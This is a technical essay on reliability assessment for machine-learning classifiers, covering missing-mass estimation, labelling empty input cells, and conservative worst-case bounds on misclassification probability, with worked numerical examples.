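When nearly every input is alone in its cell, an estimate close to 1 for the missing mass, the probability in cells never observed, is usually correct. Ben-Hamou and colleagues consider n balls thrown at random into n² equally likely urns. If the balls are 10,000 inputs and the urns are 100 million cells, about 9,999 inputs will be alone, and the true missing mass is at least 0.9999. The assessor would need about 69 million inputs to halve it. The estimate would also be 1 with the 10⁴⁰⁰ cells of the MNIST pixel space, but if real images were spread over even a tiny fraction of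 those cells, no dataset could noticeably reduce the missing mass.

A fitted density can hide how much probability lies in cells never observed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor stop testing once the tested cells cover 99% of the total probability mass, but that 99% comes from the same density estimate that ranks the cells. The assessor could check it by encoding 3,000 fresh images and counting how many fall outside the tested cells. If the true coverage were 99%, about 30 images would fall outside.

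Larger cells reduce the missing mass, because merging an empty cell with an occupied one produces an occupied cell. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the effect of using smaller cells. They divided data from wearable motion sensors into 14 states, one per activity, then into 44 by adding the sensor's tilt, and into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. Each refinement increased the share of the data in states with fewer than five examples. With still finer states, that share reached about 95%.

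Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good–Turing method, but they computed these results from observed frequencies. An unseen state has an observed frequency of zero, so the 95% includes no missing mass. The figure measures how thinly the existing data are spread, and the probability of meeting an under-supported state in use could be higher.

An assessor cannot freely enlarge a classifier's cells, because each must be small enough to have one correct label. The boundaries between cells are also artificial and can separate two almost identical images. Maurer's extension removes the boundaries by defining the missing mass as the probability that a new input lies further than a distance r from every point in the sample. The leave-one-out argument still applies, and the estimate becomes the share of sample points with no other sample point within r. Its typical error is at most √(7/n),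 or 0.026 for 10,000 inputs.

Coverage defined by distance is less stable, because a single point can cover a large share of the inputs. Maurer's example places most inputs on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in a space with a very large number of dimensions, and a few at its centre. Random points on such a sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart. If each sampled point covers everything within a distance r of 1.2, every sampled point on the sphere is isolated, and both the missing mass and its estimate are close to 1. But the centre is within 1.2 of the entire sphere, so if a single sampled input falls there, both drop to zero. The estimate is still close to the missing mass for the sample drawn, but an assessor could not predict from it how much another sample of the same size would leave uncovered.

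The held-out count also works with distances. For each new image, the assessor records the distance to the nearest training image. The share of distances above a chosen radius r estimates the missing mass, and the assessor can plot this share against r. For handwritten digits, the estimate is likely to be high at any useful radius. Both reliability papers measure distance by the largest change in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tested MNIST regions extend only 0.3. Moving a pen stroke by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a distance of nearly 1, so two ordinary examples of the same digit will usually be more than 0.3 apart.

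### Fuzzing, driving and language models

Software testers use these estimates in fuzzing, which feeds automatically generated inputs to a program in search of crashes. *STADS* (2018) treats the paths that inputs take through the program as species, and uses Good–Turing to estimate the probability that the next generated input will follow a new path. If 100 paths have appeared exactly once in 100 million inputs, the estimate is one in a million. If all remaining bugs lie on undiscovered paths, the chance that the next input reveals a bug is no higher than the chance that it follows a new path.

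The probability applies to inputs generated by the fuzzer, which may be very different from those of ordinary users. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore interprets it as the risk that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, and only for an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the assessor's. To use this probability in the cell model, an assessor would have to show that the fuzzer samples from the operational profile. Many fuzzers also generate more inputs like those that recently reached new paths. This changes the probability of each path during the campaign, but Good–Turing estimation assumes that these probabilities stay fixed. *STADS* examines the resulting bias separately.

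For automated cars, *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) measures coverage as the number of traffic scenario classes seen on test drives divided by the number of classes in the model. This ratio reveals gaps but does not estimate the probability of the unseen classes. If 90 of 100 classes have appeared, the other ten could account for one trip in ten thousand or one in ten, depending on how much driving went into the data. Scenarios that fit none of the 100 classes do not affect the score.

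*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) adds an imaginary unseen category with a chosen frequency and calculates how many recorded scenarios a dataset needs before every category, including the imaginary one, has probably appeared. A dataset of that size supports the claim that it contains every category more frequent than the chosen value. Like Painsky's bound, this limits the frequency of each unseen category but not their combined frequency. If 1,000 rare categories each had a frequency of 0.0001, a dataset of 3,000 scenarios would miss about 740 of them, and those would make up 7.4% of future traffic. The Good–Turing method would estimate that combined frequency from the same recordings.

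Missing mass leads directly to an error rate when a well-calibrated language model states arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, that nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that such a model must generate false statements of this kind at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data, less some correction terms. Their proof requires facts that follow no pattern, but images do follow patterns, and a classifier can be right about a cell it has never seen because nearby cells look similar. For a classifier, missing mass therefore measures how much probability lies in cells without observations, while the error rate in those cells remains unknown.

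### Samples that give the wrong answer

All three methods fail if the sample does not represent independent inputs from real use, and the error can go in either direction.

Video is a common source of dependence. Suppose a camera records 100 scenes, each lasting 100 frames and staying in a different cell. None of the 10,000 frames is a singleton, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0. If each scene counts as one observation instead, all 100 are singletons and the estimate is 1. Splitting the frames at random for a held-out count doesn't help, because frames from the same scene end up on both sides. Cross-validation with random splits has the same problem and tends to choose a bandwidth that is too narrow.

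The assessor should split the data by scene or journey and count each one as an independent unit. This makes the bounds much weaker. If 50 new scenes, counted as one input each, all fall in occupied cells, the 95% upper bound on the probability in unobserved cells is about 6%, however many frames the scenes contain.

*Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, applied the Good–Turing estimate to training data to predict how often a familiar passage would continue in a way not seen before. The estimate tracked how this rate changed with the number of times the passage had appeared, but it was too low overall when compared with validation data. Repetition within documents may be part of the reason, since it leaves fewer singletons than independent draws would.

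Removing near-duplicates from a dataset can push the estimate the other way, because it turns cells that held several inputs into singletons. In the extreme case, each occupied cell keeps only one input, and the Good–Turing estimate is 1 regardless of how often those inputs recur in use.

Balanced training sets distort both the density estimate and Good–Turing. Suppose a common type of sign makes up 99% of real inputs and a rare type 1%, but each fills half the training set. If the missing mass is 0.01 among common signs and 0.10 among rare ones, the balanced set gives an estimate of 0.055. The true figure is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.011, which is a fifth of the estimate. If the common signs were more varied and the two figures were swapped, the true missing mass would be 0.099 and the estimate of 0.055 would be too low. An assessor who knows how often each type occurs in use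 can estimate the missing mass for each type and weight the results by those frequencies, as long as the training examples of each type are typical of that type. The held-out count avoids the problem if the second sample comes from real use.

No method can correct for a change in the profile after the data were collected, but a held-out count is easy to repeat. An assessor could keep the same list of occupied cells and check 3,000 new unlabelled inputs against it every month. If every input in a summer sample fell in a listed cell but 5% of winter inputs did not, the first full winter sample would contain about 150 misses.

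## Giving empty cells a label or an average error rate

An estimate of the missing mass gives the total probability of the empty cells, but the sum also needs an error rate for them. The simplest options treat empty cells as ordinary ones. The assessor can guess each cell's label and then test the cell as usual, or skip the test and assign the average error rate of the cells already tested. Both options usually give much lower error estimates than counting every empty cell as a failure, and both assume that the classifier behaves in unfamiliar cells much as it does in familiar ones.

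### Letting the classifier choose the label

In Zhao and colleagues' method, the assessor runs the classifier on random points from an empty cell and takes the most frequent prediction as the cell's true label. Every other prediction counts as a mistake. Dong and colleagues keep this rule. The rule assumes that the classifier is more accurate than random guessing in every cell.

The vote must have labelled many of the cells in the unit-square example. Neither paper gives the number of data points, but the Siemens challenge provided three labelled datasets of different sizes, the largest with at most 50,000 points. If the example uses one of them, at least 12,500 of its 62,500 cells were empty, and probably many more, because some points share a cell. If the points were distributed uniformly at random, about 28,000 cells would be empty with 50,000 points and about 53,000 with 10,000 points.

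To see what the vote measures, let q(k) be the share of draws from a cell that the classifier assigns to class k. If the cell has one true label, then

estimated error rate = 1 − (largest q(k))

true error rate = 1 − q(true label)

The estimated error rate matches the true one when the true label is also the most frequent prediction, and is too low otherwise. The vote therefore measures how consistent the classifier is within the cell, which is the robustness that Zhao and colleagues distinguish from correctness.

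The worst case is a cell where the classifier gives every input the same wrong label. Every draw agrees with the vote, so the estimated error rate is 0 when the true rate is 1. Suppose the empty cells have a total mass of 0.02, and the classifier fails this way in cells that make up 5% of that mass and makes no mistakes in the rest. The empty cells then contribute 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to pmi, but the vote-based estimate of their contribution is 0. If the target for pmi is 0.001, errors in the empty cells alone reach it, and the estimate includes none of them.

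Drawing more points does not help, because it only makes it more certain which label the classifier assigns most often. The variance formula does not help either, since it returns zero when all the draws get the same label. The vote depends little on the true labels. If a programmer swapped "red" and "green" in the output of a nearly perfect classifier, its measured error rate in the occupied cells would rise from almost 0 to almost 1, but the estimate in the empty cells would not change.

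### Why beating chance is not enough

With two classes, a classifier that beats random guessing gives the right label more than half the time, so the vote is correct given enough draws. With ten classes, it only has to be right more than 10% of the time to beat random guessing. Suppose it assigns 15% of the draws in a cell to the true label and 85% to one wrong label. It still beats random guessing, as assumed, but the vote picks the wrong label, and the estimated error rate is 0.15 when the true rate is 0.85.

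With K labels, the most frequent one receives at least 1/K of the draws, so the error rate estimated from the vote cannot exceed 1 − 1/K. If the classifier is barely more accurate than chance and all its wrong answers are the same class, the estimate is too low by almost 1 − 2/K.

| Classes | Highest error rate the vote can report | Largest possible understatement if the classifier beats chance |
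|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The row for five classes would apply to a small ground vehicle that Dong and colleagues tested, which had to tell five kinds of traffic sign apart. The vote is right only if the true label is the most common prediction in the cell. An accuracy above one half guarantees this for any number of classes, but that is a much stronger assumption than better-than-chance accuracy.

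Even the weaker assumption is hard to check, because checking it in an empty cell requires the label that the vote was meant to replace. Dong and colleagues argue that misclassifications inside an empty cell should be relatively rare if the classifier performs fairly well overall. But a classifier with 98% overall accuracy could have a 2% error rate in every cell, in which case the vote works. It could also get everything wrong in cells holding 2% of the operational mass, and the vote would then miss every mistake.

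They concede that their assumption is strong if the input space contains "failure regions", where the classifier does worse than random labelling. To address this, they propose a new way of detecting such regions or a larger budget for people to label the cells.

An assessor can test the vote on cells whose labels are known. In a very small cell, the classifier will usually give every draw the same label, so the vote will be right about as often as the classifier is. If wrong votes explain the whole gap between test error and estimated pmi in the sparse synthetic dataset, the cells the classifier consistently gets wrong hold about 7% of the operational mass. The same reasoning gives about 1.3% for the running example.

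### Where the vote overstates the error

The vote can also count correct predictions as mistakes if the boundary between two classes runs through an empty cell. The Siemens challenge rules out overlap between the classes but does not require a gap between them. If a cell is 70% red and 30% green and the classifier is perfect, the vote labels the whole cell red. The correct green predictions then count as mistakes, and the estimated error rate is 0.3.

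Suppose the boundary is a vertical line across the unit square, the operational profile is flat and every cell on the line is empty. The line passes through one column of 250 cells, which holds 0.4% of the mass. If the line is equally likely to fall anywhere within the column, the smaller side takes up a quarter of each cell on average. The vote would then give a perfect classifier a pmi of 0.004 × 0.25 = 0.001, about a fifth of the published estimate for the running example. Halving the width of the cells would halve this figure without any change to the classifier.

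Kernel density estimation puts some probability mass in any gap between the classes, where no inputs occur, so disagreements among the draws there also add to the estimate. These false mistakes can offset some of the real ones that the vote misses, but the two amounts need not be equal. An estimate that looks reasonable may therefore contain two large errors that happen to cancel.

### Giving the remaining cells the average

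An assessor who cannot test every cell needs a value for the rest. Zhao and colleagues explicitly use the average over the cells already tested. The estimator that Dong and colleagues use for images has the same effect, although they don't mention an average for the untested cells. They test neighbourhoods around randomly selected data points, multiply each error rate by the neighbourhood's estimated mass, add the products, and divide by the sum of those masses.

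The division fills in the missing values. Let M be the total mass of the tested regions and S the sum of mass times error rate over them. Then

S / M = S + (1 − M) × (S / M)

The right-hand side is the measured contribution plus the untested mass multiplied by the average error rate of the tested neighbourhoods. In the worked allocation, M was 0.97 and S was 0.00388, so S/M is 0.0040, of which the default contributes only 0.00012. If the tested neighbourhoods held 1% of the operational mass, 99% of the estimate would come from the default, and readers couldn't tell this from the published figure. Dong and colleagues recommend checking the list of neighbourhoods for bias and rebuilding it if necessary. An assessor could also report M beside the estimate to show how much of it comes from the default.

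The average is a fair default only if the tested cells resemble the untested ones. Zhao and colleagues test the cells with the most mass first, and Dong and colleagues test around existing data points, many of which the classifier has trained on. Their MNIST result uses all 70,000 images, including 60,000 from the training set. Classifiers tend to do better on inputs they have trained on, as the error rates of Dong and colleagues' own models show. Two of those models had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the classifier.

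| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Test error ÷ training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.0005 | 0.0180 | 36 |
| Synthetic, sparse | 0.0037 | 0.0800 | 22 |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.0004 | 0.0079 | 20 |
| MNIST, normal training | 0.0051 | 0.0235 | 4.6 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0173 | 0.0212 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR10, normal training | 0.0190 | 0.0854 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR10, adversarial training | 0.0013 | 0.1628 | 125 |

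These errors are for single inputs, so the ratios do not apply exactly to whole cells. Still, the classifier did worse on fresh inputs in all seven cases, usually by a wide margin. An average error rate taken mostly around training points is therefore likely to be too low for cells that contain no training points.

### Counting common inputs twice

The weights in the image estimator cause a separate problem. If the data are a random sample from the operational profile, as Dong and colleagues assume, common kinds of input already appear more often among the data points. Choosing neighbourhoods at random from those points and then weighting each by its estimated mass counts their frequency twice. With p for a cell's mass and e for its error rate, a large sample gives approximately

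Σ p² e / Σ p²

instead of Σ p e.

Suppose 90% of inputs fall in common cells, each with a mass of 0.01 and an error rate of 0.001. The other 10% fall in rare cells, each with a mass of 0.00001 and an error rate of 0.05. The true pmi is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, most of which comes from the rare cells. The weighted estimator gives about 0.0010, because each data point in a rare cell has a thousandth of the weight of one in a common cell.

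The effect can be severe in a latent space with many dimensions. Suppose the images of one digit lie twice as close together in each of eight dimensions as the images of the other nine digits. Their density is then 2⁸, or 256, times as high. If every digit has the same number of images, that digit would receive about 97% of the total weight.

Something like this may have happened with MNIST. For the normally trained classifier, Dong and colleagues report a pmi of 0.000474, about a fiftieth of the test error. When they weighted every neighbourhood equally, the average error rate was higher than the test error. They attribute the difference to a very uneven operational profile. But the images were their only evidence about that profile, and a plain average over the images already reflects it. For CIFAR10, where the estimated density was flatter, the pmi and the equally weighted average were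 closer.

When the data do not represent real use, the assessor should weight each point by its density in the operational profile divided by its density in the dataset. If the assessor estimates both densities from the same data, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the weights have no effect.

### Averages that do cover empty cells

The assessor can avoid much of this trouble by drawing labelled inputs that were not used in training from the operational profile, measuring the error rate of the cell around each, and averaging the results with equal weights. An input falls in cell i with probability pᵢ, so the expected value of the average is Σ pᵢeᵢ, which is pmi. This expected value includes previously empty cells in proportion to their probability, so the assessor does not need a default for them.

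The method needs as many labelled inputs as ordinary testing if each cell contains only successes or only failures, because testing the neighbourhood of an input then gives the same answer as testing the input itself. The neighbourhood tests add information only when cells contain both successes and failures.

An assessor who wants a separate figure for the empty cells can adapt the leave-one-out argument behind Good–Turing, because the label of a singleton shows whether the classifier copes in a cell that the other inputs left empty. Averaging over the sample gives

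contribution of empty cells ≈ (1/n) × (sum of the error rates of cells seen exactly once)

This contribution equals the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass multiplied by the average error rate of the singleton cells. With 10,000 inputs and 200 singletons whose cells have an average error rate of 0.03, the contribution is 0.0006. Using an average of 0.004 from all tested cells would give 0.00008. The singletons are a better guide because they come mostly from rare cells, as will the inputs that fall in the empty cells.

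As before, the classifier must not have trained on these inputs. Two hundred singletons are also a small sample. If the classifier gets six of them wrong, the average is 0.03, but the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.06. When every input is alone in its cell, the formula reduces to the plain average over the sample.

### Asking people for labels

Replacing the vote with human judgement may not require labelling every empty cell. The assessor can choose empty cells at random in proportion to their estimated mass, generate an image from each, and ask people to label it. If the classifier is wrong throughout cells that hold 5% of the empty mass, labelling 59 cells gives a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Labelling 1,000 would find about 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the empty mass is 0.02, the estimated contribution of these cells to the overall error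 rate would be about 0.001, with a standard error of about 0.00014.

Labellers need a "none of these" option because some of the chosen cells will contain only images that could never occur, and forcing a label on them would produce meaningless error rates. The share of "none of these" answers would also help the assessor judge how much of the estimated mass in empty cells belongs to images that could occur.

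Dong and colleagues also mention a method by Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo that chooses which inputs to label using side information about likely misclassifications, but keeps the accuracy estimate unbiased. Roughly, an assessor might pick suspicious inputs ten times as often as others and then count each a tenth as much. When the suspicions are well founded, this finds more mistakes with the same number of labels. But an assessor who relies on the classifier's confidence will rarely choose inputs from a region where the classifier is confidently wrong. The estimate is still right on average, but a small sample may contain none of those mistakes.

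### Borrowing labels from neighbours

Another option is to give an empty cell the label of the nearest data point. Over short distances, this follows from the model's existing assumption that inputs with different labels are always at least 0.004013 apart. A labelled point therefore determines the label of any real input closer than that in both coordinates. These inputs lie in a square with about four times the area of a cell, so the square extends into neighbouring cells that may be empty.

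Further away, the neighbour's label is a guess, and most of its mistakes will lie near the boundary between classes. For n points spread evenly at random over the unit square, with a straight boundary of length 1, the nearest point has the wrong label over an area of approximately

1 / (π√n)

The average distance to the nearest point is 1/(2√n), and averaging over all directions and both sides of the boundary gives the result. With 10,000 points, the result is 0.0032, about two thirds of the estimated pmi in the running example. Since that classifier also makes most of its mistakes near the boundary, the assessor could not easily tell the classifier's mistakes from the neighbour's. Neighbour labels are more useful far from the boundary, where they could reveal a large region that the classifier gets wrong and the vote would miss.

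Labelling empty cells is harder for images. Copying the label of the closest training image, measured by straight-line distance between pixel values, gives the right answer for about 97% of MNIST test images. The normally trained classifier in the table gets 97.65% right, so the copied labels are slightly less accurate than the classifier they are supposed to check. People can still use disagreements between the two to choose which images to inspect.

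### Automated oracles and simulation

In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever determines whether an output is correct. Dong and colleagues cite work by Guerriero on automated oracles for machine learning as a possible way to relax their assumption about the vote. An automated oracle might be a second classifier or a set of rules that correct answers should obey.

The accuracy such an oracle needs depends on how rare mistakes are. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of mistakes that the oracle catches, and f the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. The apparent error rate is

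s × e + f × (1 − e)

If the oracle catches 80% of mistakes (s = 0.8) and wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs (f = 0.02), a true error rate of 0.05 appears as 0.059. A true rate of 0.004 appears as 0.023, almost six times the true value, because false alarms outnumber real mistakes. An assessor who knows s and f can solve the equation for e, but can measure s and f only on inputs with known labels. The oracle may catch fewer mistakes in empty cells, especially if it learned from the same data as the classifier. In the earlier example, failing cells contributed 0.001. A second classifier used as the oracle would reveal only 0.0004 of this if it made the same mistake in 60% of those cells by mass.

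A simulator avoids the labelling problem because whoever builds a scene knows what is in it. In the game Siemens describes, one player chooses which part of the unit square is red and so knows the label of every point, while the other player sees only a sample. Dong and colleagues had a similar advantage with their underwater vehicle because they placed six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a docking cage, in a simulated water tank. They collected training images in a larger simulated pool.

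They argue that simulation can support a safety case if its realism is justified, it covers enough scenarios, and some testing takes place in the real world. The first condition is especially hard to meet for empty cells, because a simulated image and a photograph of the same scene will almost never match closely enough in every pixel to fall in the same small cell. The simulator provides correct labels for the cells that its own images fall in, so the assessor also needs evidence, such as a set of real scenes recreated in the simulator, that the classifier makes mistakes equally often on simulated and real images.

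## Counting unverified probability as failure

Guessed labels, averages and simulated images all depend on an assumption about how the classifier behaves where nobody has checked it. An assessor who cannot defend such an assumption can count every unverified input as a mistake. This gives an upper bound on pmi that may be far above the true value.

### The worst-case formula

Let u be the unverified mass, and let a be an upper limit on the average error rate in the remaining cells, weighted by mass. The verified cells contribute at most a(1 − u) to pmi. The unverified cells contribute at most u, because no error rate can exceed 1. Adding the two gives

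pmi ≤ a(1 − u) + u

In the worked allocation, a is 0.004 and u is 0.030, so the bound is 0.00388 + 0.030, or about 0.034. The assessor cannot lower it without new evidence or a new assumption, because a classifier that behaves as measured in the verified cells and gets every other input wrong would have produced the same test results.

The formula can also be written as a + u(1 − a). When a is small, any increase in u raises the bound by almost the same amount. To meet a target t, the assessor needs

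u ≤ (t − a) / (1 − a)

Even a classifier that made no mistakes in the verified cells could not get a bound below the unverified mass, u. To meet a target of 0.01, the allocation's unverified mass would have to fall from 0.030 to about 0.006.

The cell models seldom count unverified probability as failure. Zhao et al. and Dong et al. both set the error rate of every cross-boundary cell to 1, so they don't have to choose a label for it, and they expect such cells to be rare. For the low-mass cells left untested by their ranking, Zhao et al. offer a worst-case value such as 1 as an alternative to the average. At their 99% threshold, the worst-case value adds at most 0.01 to pmi, which is about twice their whole estimate for the running example. The image version by Dong et al. doesn't include this option.

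Both papers label empty cells by vote instead of applying the rule to them. A cell with conflicting labels therefore counts as a total failure, while an empty cell can count as nearly error-free. This is hard to justify, because conflicting labels are at least some evidence. For example, if a cell contains red and green points and the classifier labels the whole cell red, it is right about the red points, so the cell's error rate is below 1.

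### Deriving the rule from failure-free tests

The value of 1 also follows from a standard statistical calculation. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) studied what an assessor can claim when the mix of tests differs from the mix of demands in use. Their main example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Each class of demand is a type of plant incident, and the classes do not overlap, so they can stand in for cells.

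Suppose class i has operational mass pᵢ and an unknown failure rate qᵢ, and the system has passed all nᵢ tests in it. The probability of passing every test in every class is

(1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − qₘ)^nₘ

For a bound with 95% confidence, the assessor keeps every combination of failure rates for which this product is at least 0.05. The bound is the largest pfd, Σ pᵢqᵢ, among those combinations.

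A class with no tests has an exponent of zero, so its factor equals 1 whatever its failure rate. Raising that rate to 1 increases the pfd without making the test results less likely. The maximum therefore always occurs when untested classes fail on every demand.

Bishop and Povyakalo simplify the search by replacing (1 − q)ⁿ with e^(−qn), which is never smaller. This can only raise the bound. The condition on the failure rates becomes

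n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ ≤ ln(1/α)

where 1 − α is the confidence level. The right-hand side works like a budget, of about 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Think of each class as a bin that holds at most pᵢ of pfd. Filling the bin means raising the class's failure rate to 1, which uses nᵢ of the budget. The cost per unit of pfd is nᵢ/pᵢ, so the worst case comes from filling the cheapest bins first until the budget runs out, usually partway through a bin. Untested classes cost nothing. They fill first, and the whole budget is still there for the others.

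### A five-class example

In their numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes:

| Class | Operational mass | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 234 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 540 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 720 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 1,500 |

The tests match the operational profile, so the rate is 3,000 per unit of pfd in every bin, and the order in which the bins are filled doesn't matter. The 95% bound is 3.0/3,000, or 0.0010.

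If the six tests from class 3 are removed, its bin fills without using any of the budget and adds 0.002 to the bound. The budget still allows 0.0010 from the other classes, so losing 0.2% of the tests triples the bound to 0.0030. The worst-case formula gives the same answer with u = 0.002 and a = 3.0/2,994.

Bishop and Povyakalo also give a shorter formula, which assumes that the budget runs out before the cheapest bin is full:

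bound = (largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

The formula divides by zero when a class has no tests. It also doesn't limit what one class can contribute, although class 3 can never add more than its mass of 0.002. The table compares the methods as tests are added back to class 3. The last column gives the solution to the original problem without the exponential approximation.

| Tests in class 3 | Single-bin formula | Bin-filling | Without the approximation |
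|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite value | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 0.0060 | 0.0027 | 0.0021 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0023 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

At 95% confidence, the single-bin formula agrees with bin-filling from three tests onwards. Filling a bin that contains three tests requires a budget of 3, just over the 2.996 available, so the bin cannot fill completely. At 99% confidence the budget is 4.6, so the two methods agree from five tests onwards. In the exact calculation, a single passed test rules out a failure rate of 1, because a class that always fails would have failed that test, but a rate of 0.95 would still be possible.

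The calculation also shows that testing other cells does little to offset untested ones. Suppose a classifier had passed 1,000 tests in every one of the 62,500 cells on the unit square. No cell there has an estimated mass above 0.000064, so the budget of 3.0 would allow a pmi of at most 0.0000002. If cells with a total mass of 0.01 were instead left untested, the bound would rise to just over 0.01, despite about 60 million passed tests in the other cells.

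This happens because the method treats each class as unrelated to the rest. *More Agents, More Reliable?* takes the opposite approach and gives all classes a shared prior distribution, so that results in one class inform the estimates for another. Three language models read hazard statements from pages about chemicals. None of them failed in 18 to 20 runs on substances with a single hazard statement, but the upper ends of their estimated failure rates there were 0.076, 0.115 and 0.137. The order follows how often each model failed on the other substances. (These figures are averages under the least favourable prior considered, so they are not confidence bounds.)

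Under a shared prior, even a class with no tests would get a failure probability estimate below 1. The assessor would have to argue that the classes are alike, just as when giving untested cells the average. Random tests drawn from the whole profile can also bound the overall failure probability across all cells, without this assumption.

### Doubt about a claim

A nearly identical formula appears in work on expert judgement. When regulators assessed the protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported a pfd of 0.0001. Some of the reasoning at the time was that they were fairly confident of 0.0001, so the weaker claim of 0.001 was safe enough to treat as true. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, asked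 when this reasoning is valid.

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is at most y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts probability 1 − x on a pfd of exactly y, and probability x on a system that always fails. The expert's probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

Replacing y with a and x with u gives the worst-case formula for cells. The expert's bound can never be smaller than x, just as the bound for cells can never be smaller than u. To claim 0.001 based on a belief in 0.0001, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in that belief. Few experts could justify that, and Bishop and colleagues judged the approach "too conservative to have practical usefulness" when it rests on prior belief alone.

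However, the doubt x concerns whether a claim about the whole system is true, while u is the frequency of inputs in the unverified region. If both are 0.01 and there are no other errors, both worst cases give an average of 100 failures over 10,000 inputs. With u, about 100 inputs are in the unverified region, and all of them fail. With x, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance that all 10,000 inputs fail.

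An expert's doubt and the unverified probability u also respond differently to evidence. If an expert starts with 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.0005, the formula gives a worst-case pfd of 0.0105. After one successful demand, the worst case falls to 0.0030, because a system that always fails would have failed that demand. After 50 successes it is 0.00057, close to the original claim, although it can never drop below 0.0005. Each success is evidence against the whole system being bad. Successes in verified cells don't reduce u, which falls only when the assessor gets evidence from the unverified region.

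### Combining the confidence levels of a and u

In practice, a and u are both estimates. The value of the worst-case formula rises with each, so the assessor can use an upper confidence bound for both. If each bound has 95% confidence, the combined result may have less, because either bound could be wrong.

The simplest correction is the Bonferroni correction, which adds the chances of error and holds however the errors are related. If two bounds each have 97.5% confidence, each has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most 5%. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) combines the parts of a safety argument in different ways depending on how independent they are. Assuming independence here would raise the combined confidence only from 95% to 95.06%. The assumption would also be hard to defend, because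 a dataset with too many easy scenes could make both a and u too low.

Suppose a held-out count of 10,000 inputs finds 200 outside the verified cells, and the classifier gets 39 of the other 9,800 wrong. The bounds with 97.5% confidence are 0.0229 for u and 0.0054 for a, which combine to give

0.0054 × (1 − 0.0229) + 0.0229 ≈ 0.0282

Using 95% bounds for both would give 0.0276, but would guarantee only 90% confidence. The correction makes little difference here. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) similarly finds that the correction only slightly increases the number of tests for programs proved correct except in one small region. That analysis assumes the operational distribution is known exactly, so the size of the region adds no uncertainty. For a classifier, the assessor usually has to estimate that size.

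When both figures come from one sample, as here, the assessor can avoid the correction by making a single count. An input counts as a failure if it falls outside the verified cells or if the classifier's answer differs from the cell's label. This gives 239 failures in 10,000 inputs, with a 95% upper bound of 0.0266. Nobody has to label the new inputs, because those inside verified cells take their cell's label and the rest count as failures.

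An assessor might instead want one probability with no confidence level attached. If x is the doubt about a, the most pessimistic combination is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − x)(1 − u)

With a = 0.004, x = 0.05 and u = 0.030, this comes to 0.082, mostly because of x. The calculation also requires x to be a degree of belief. Calculating a 95% confidence bound from test results does not give the bound a 95% probability of being true, so the assessor cannot set x to 0.05 on that basis. Reporting the bound and its confidence level separately is usually better.

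### When the bound is too low

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the value assigned to the unverified cells is never too low. The bound can still be wrong if a or u is wrong.

If u is too small, the bound is too low, because any mass the assessor wrongly treats as verified gets an error rate of at most a instead of 1. For example, if the density estimate puts 99% of the mass in the tested cells but 5% of fresh inputs fall outside them, the unverified cells should add about 0.05 to the bound, not 0.01. Adding up the estimated masses of the untested cells can also make u too small, because it leaves out any probability that has leaked from the input space. Subtracting the mass of the tested cells from 1 counts that probability as failure, which is safe but may be excessive.

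Wrong labels in verified cells can hide mistakes in a. In the sparse synthetic dataset, counting cells labelled by vote as verified would make u zero, so the worst-case rule would add nothing, even though the classifier may consistently fail on about 7% of the operational mass.

The bound can hold despite some hidden mistakes, because the unverified cells probably fail less often than the rule assumes. If their true error rate were 13%, the allocation's bound would have a margin of 0.030 × 0.87, or about 0.026. This margin shrinks as the assessor verifies more cells. With an unverified mass of 0.001, the margin would cover at most 0.001 of hidden error, so the labels matter more as the unverified mass falls.

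Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations may contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If the 3,000 tests in the five-class example were 300 groups of ten near-copies, the assessor might have only 300 independent results, and the bound would be 0.010 rather than 0.0010.

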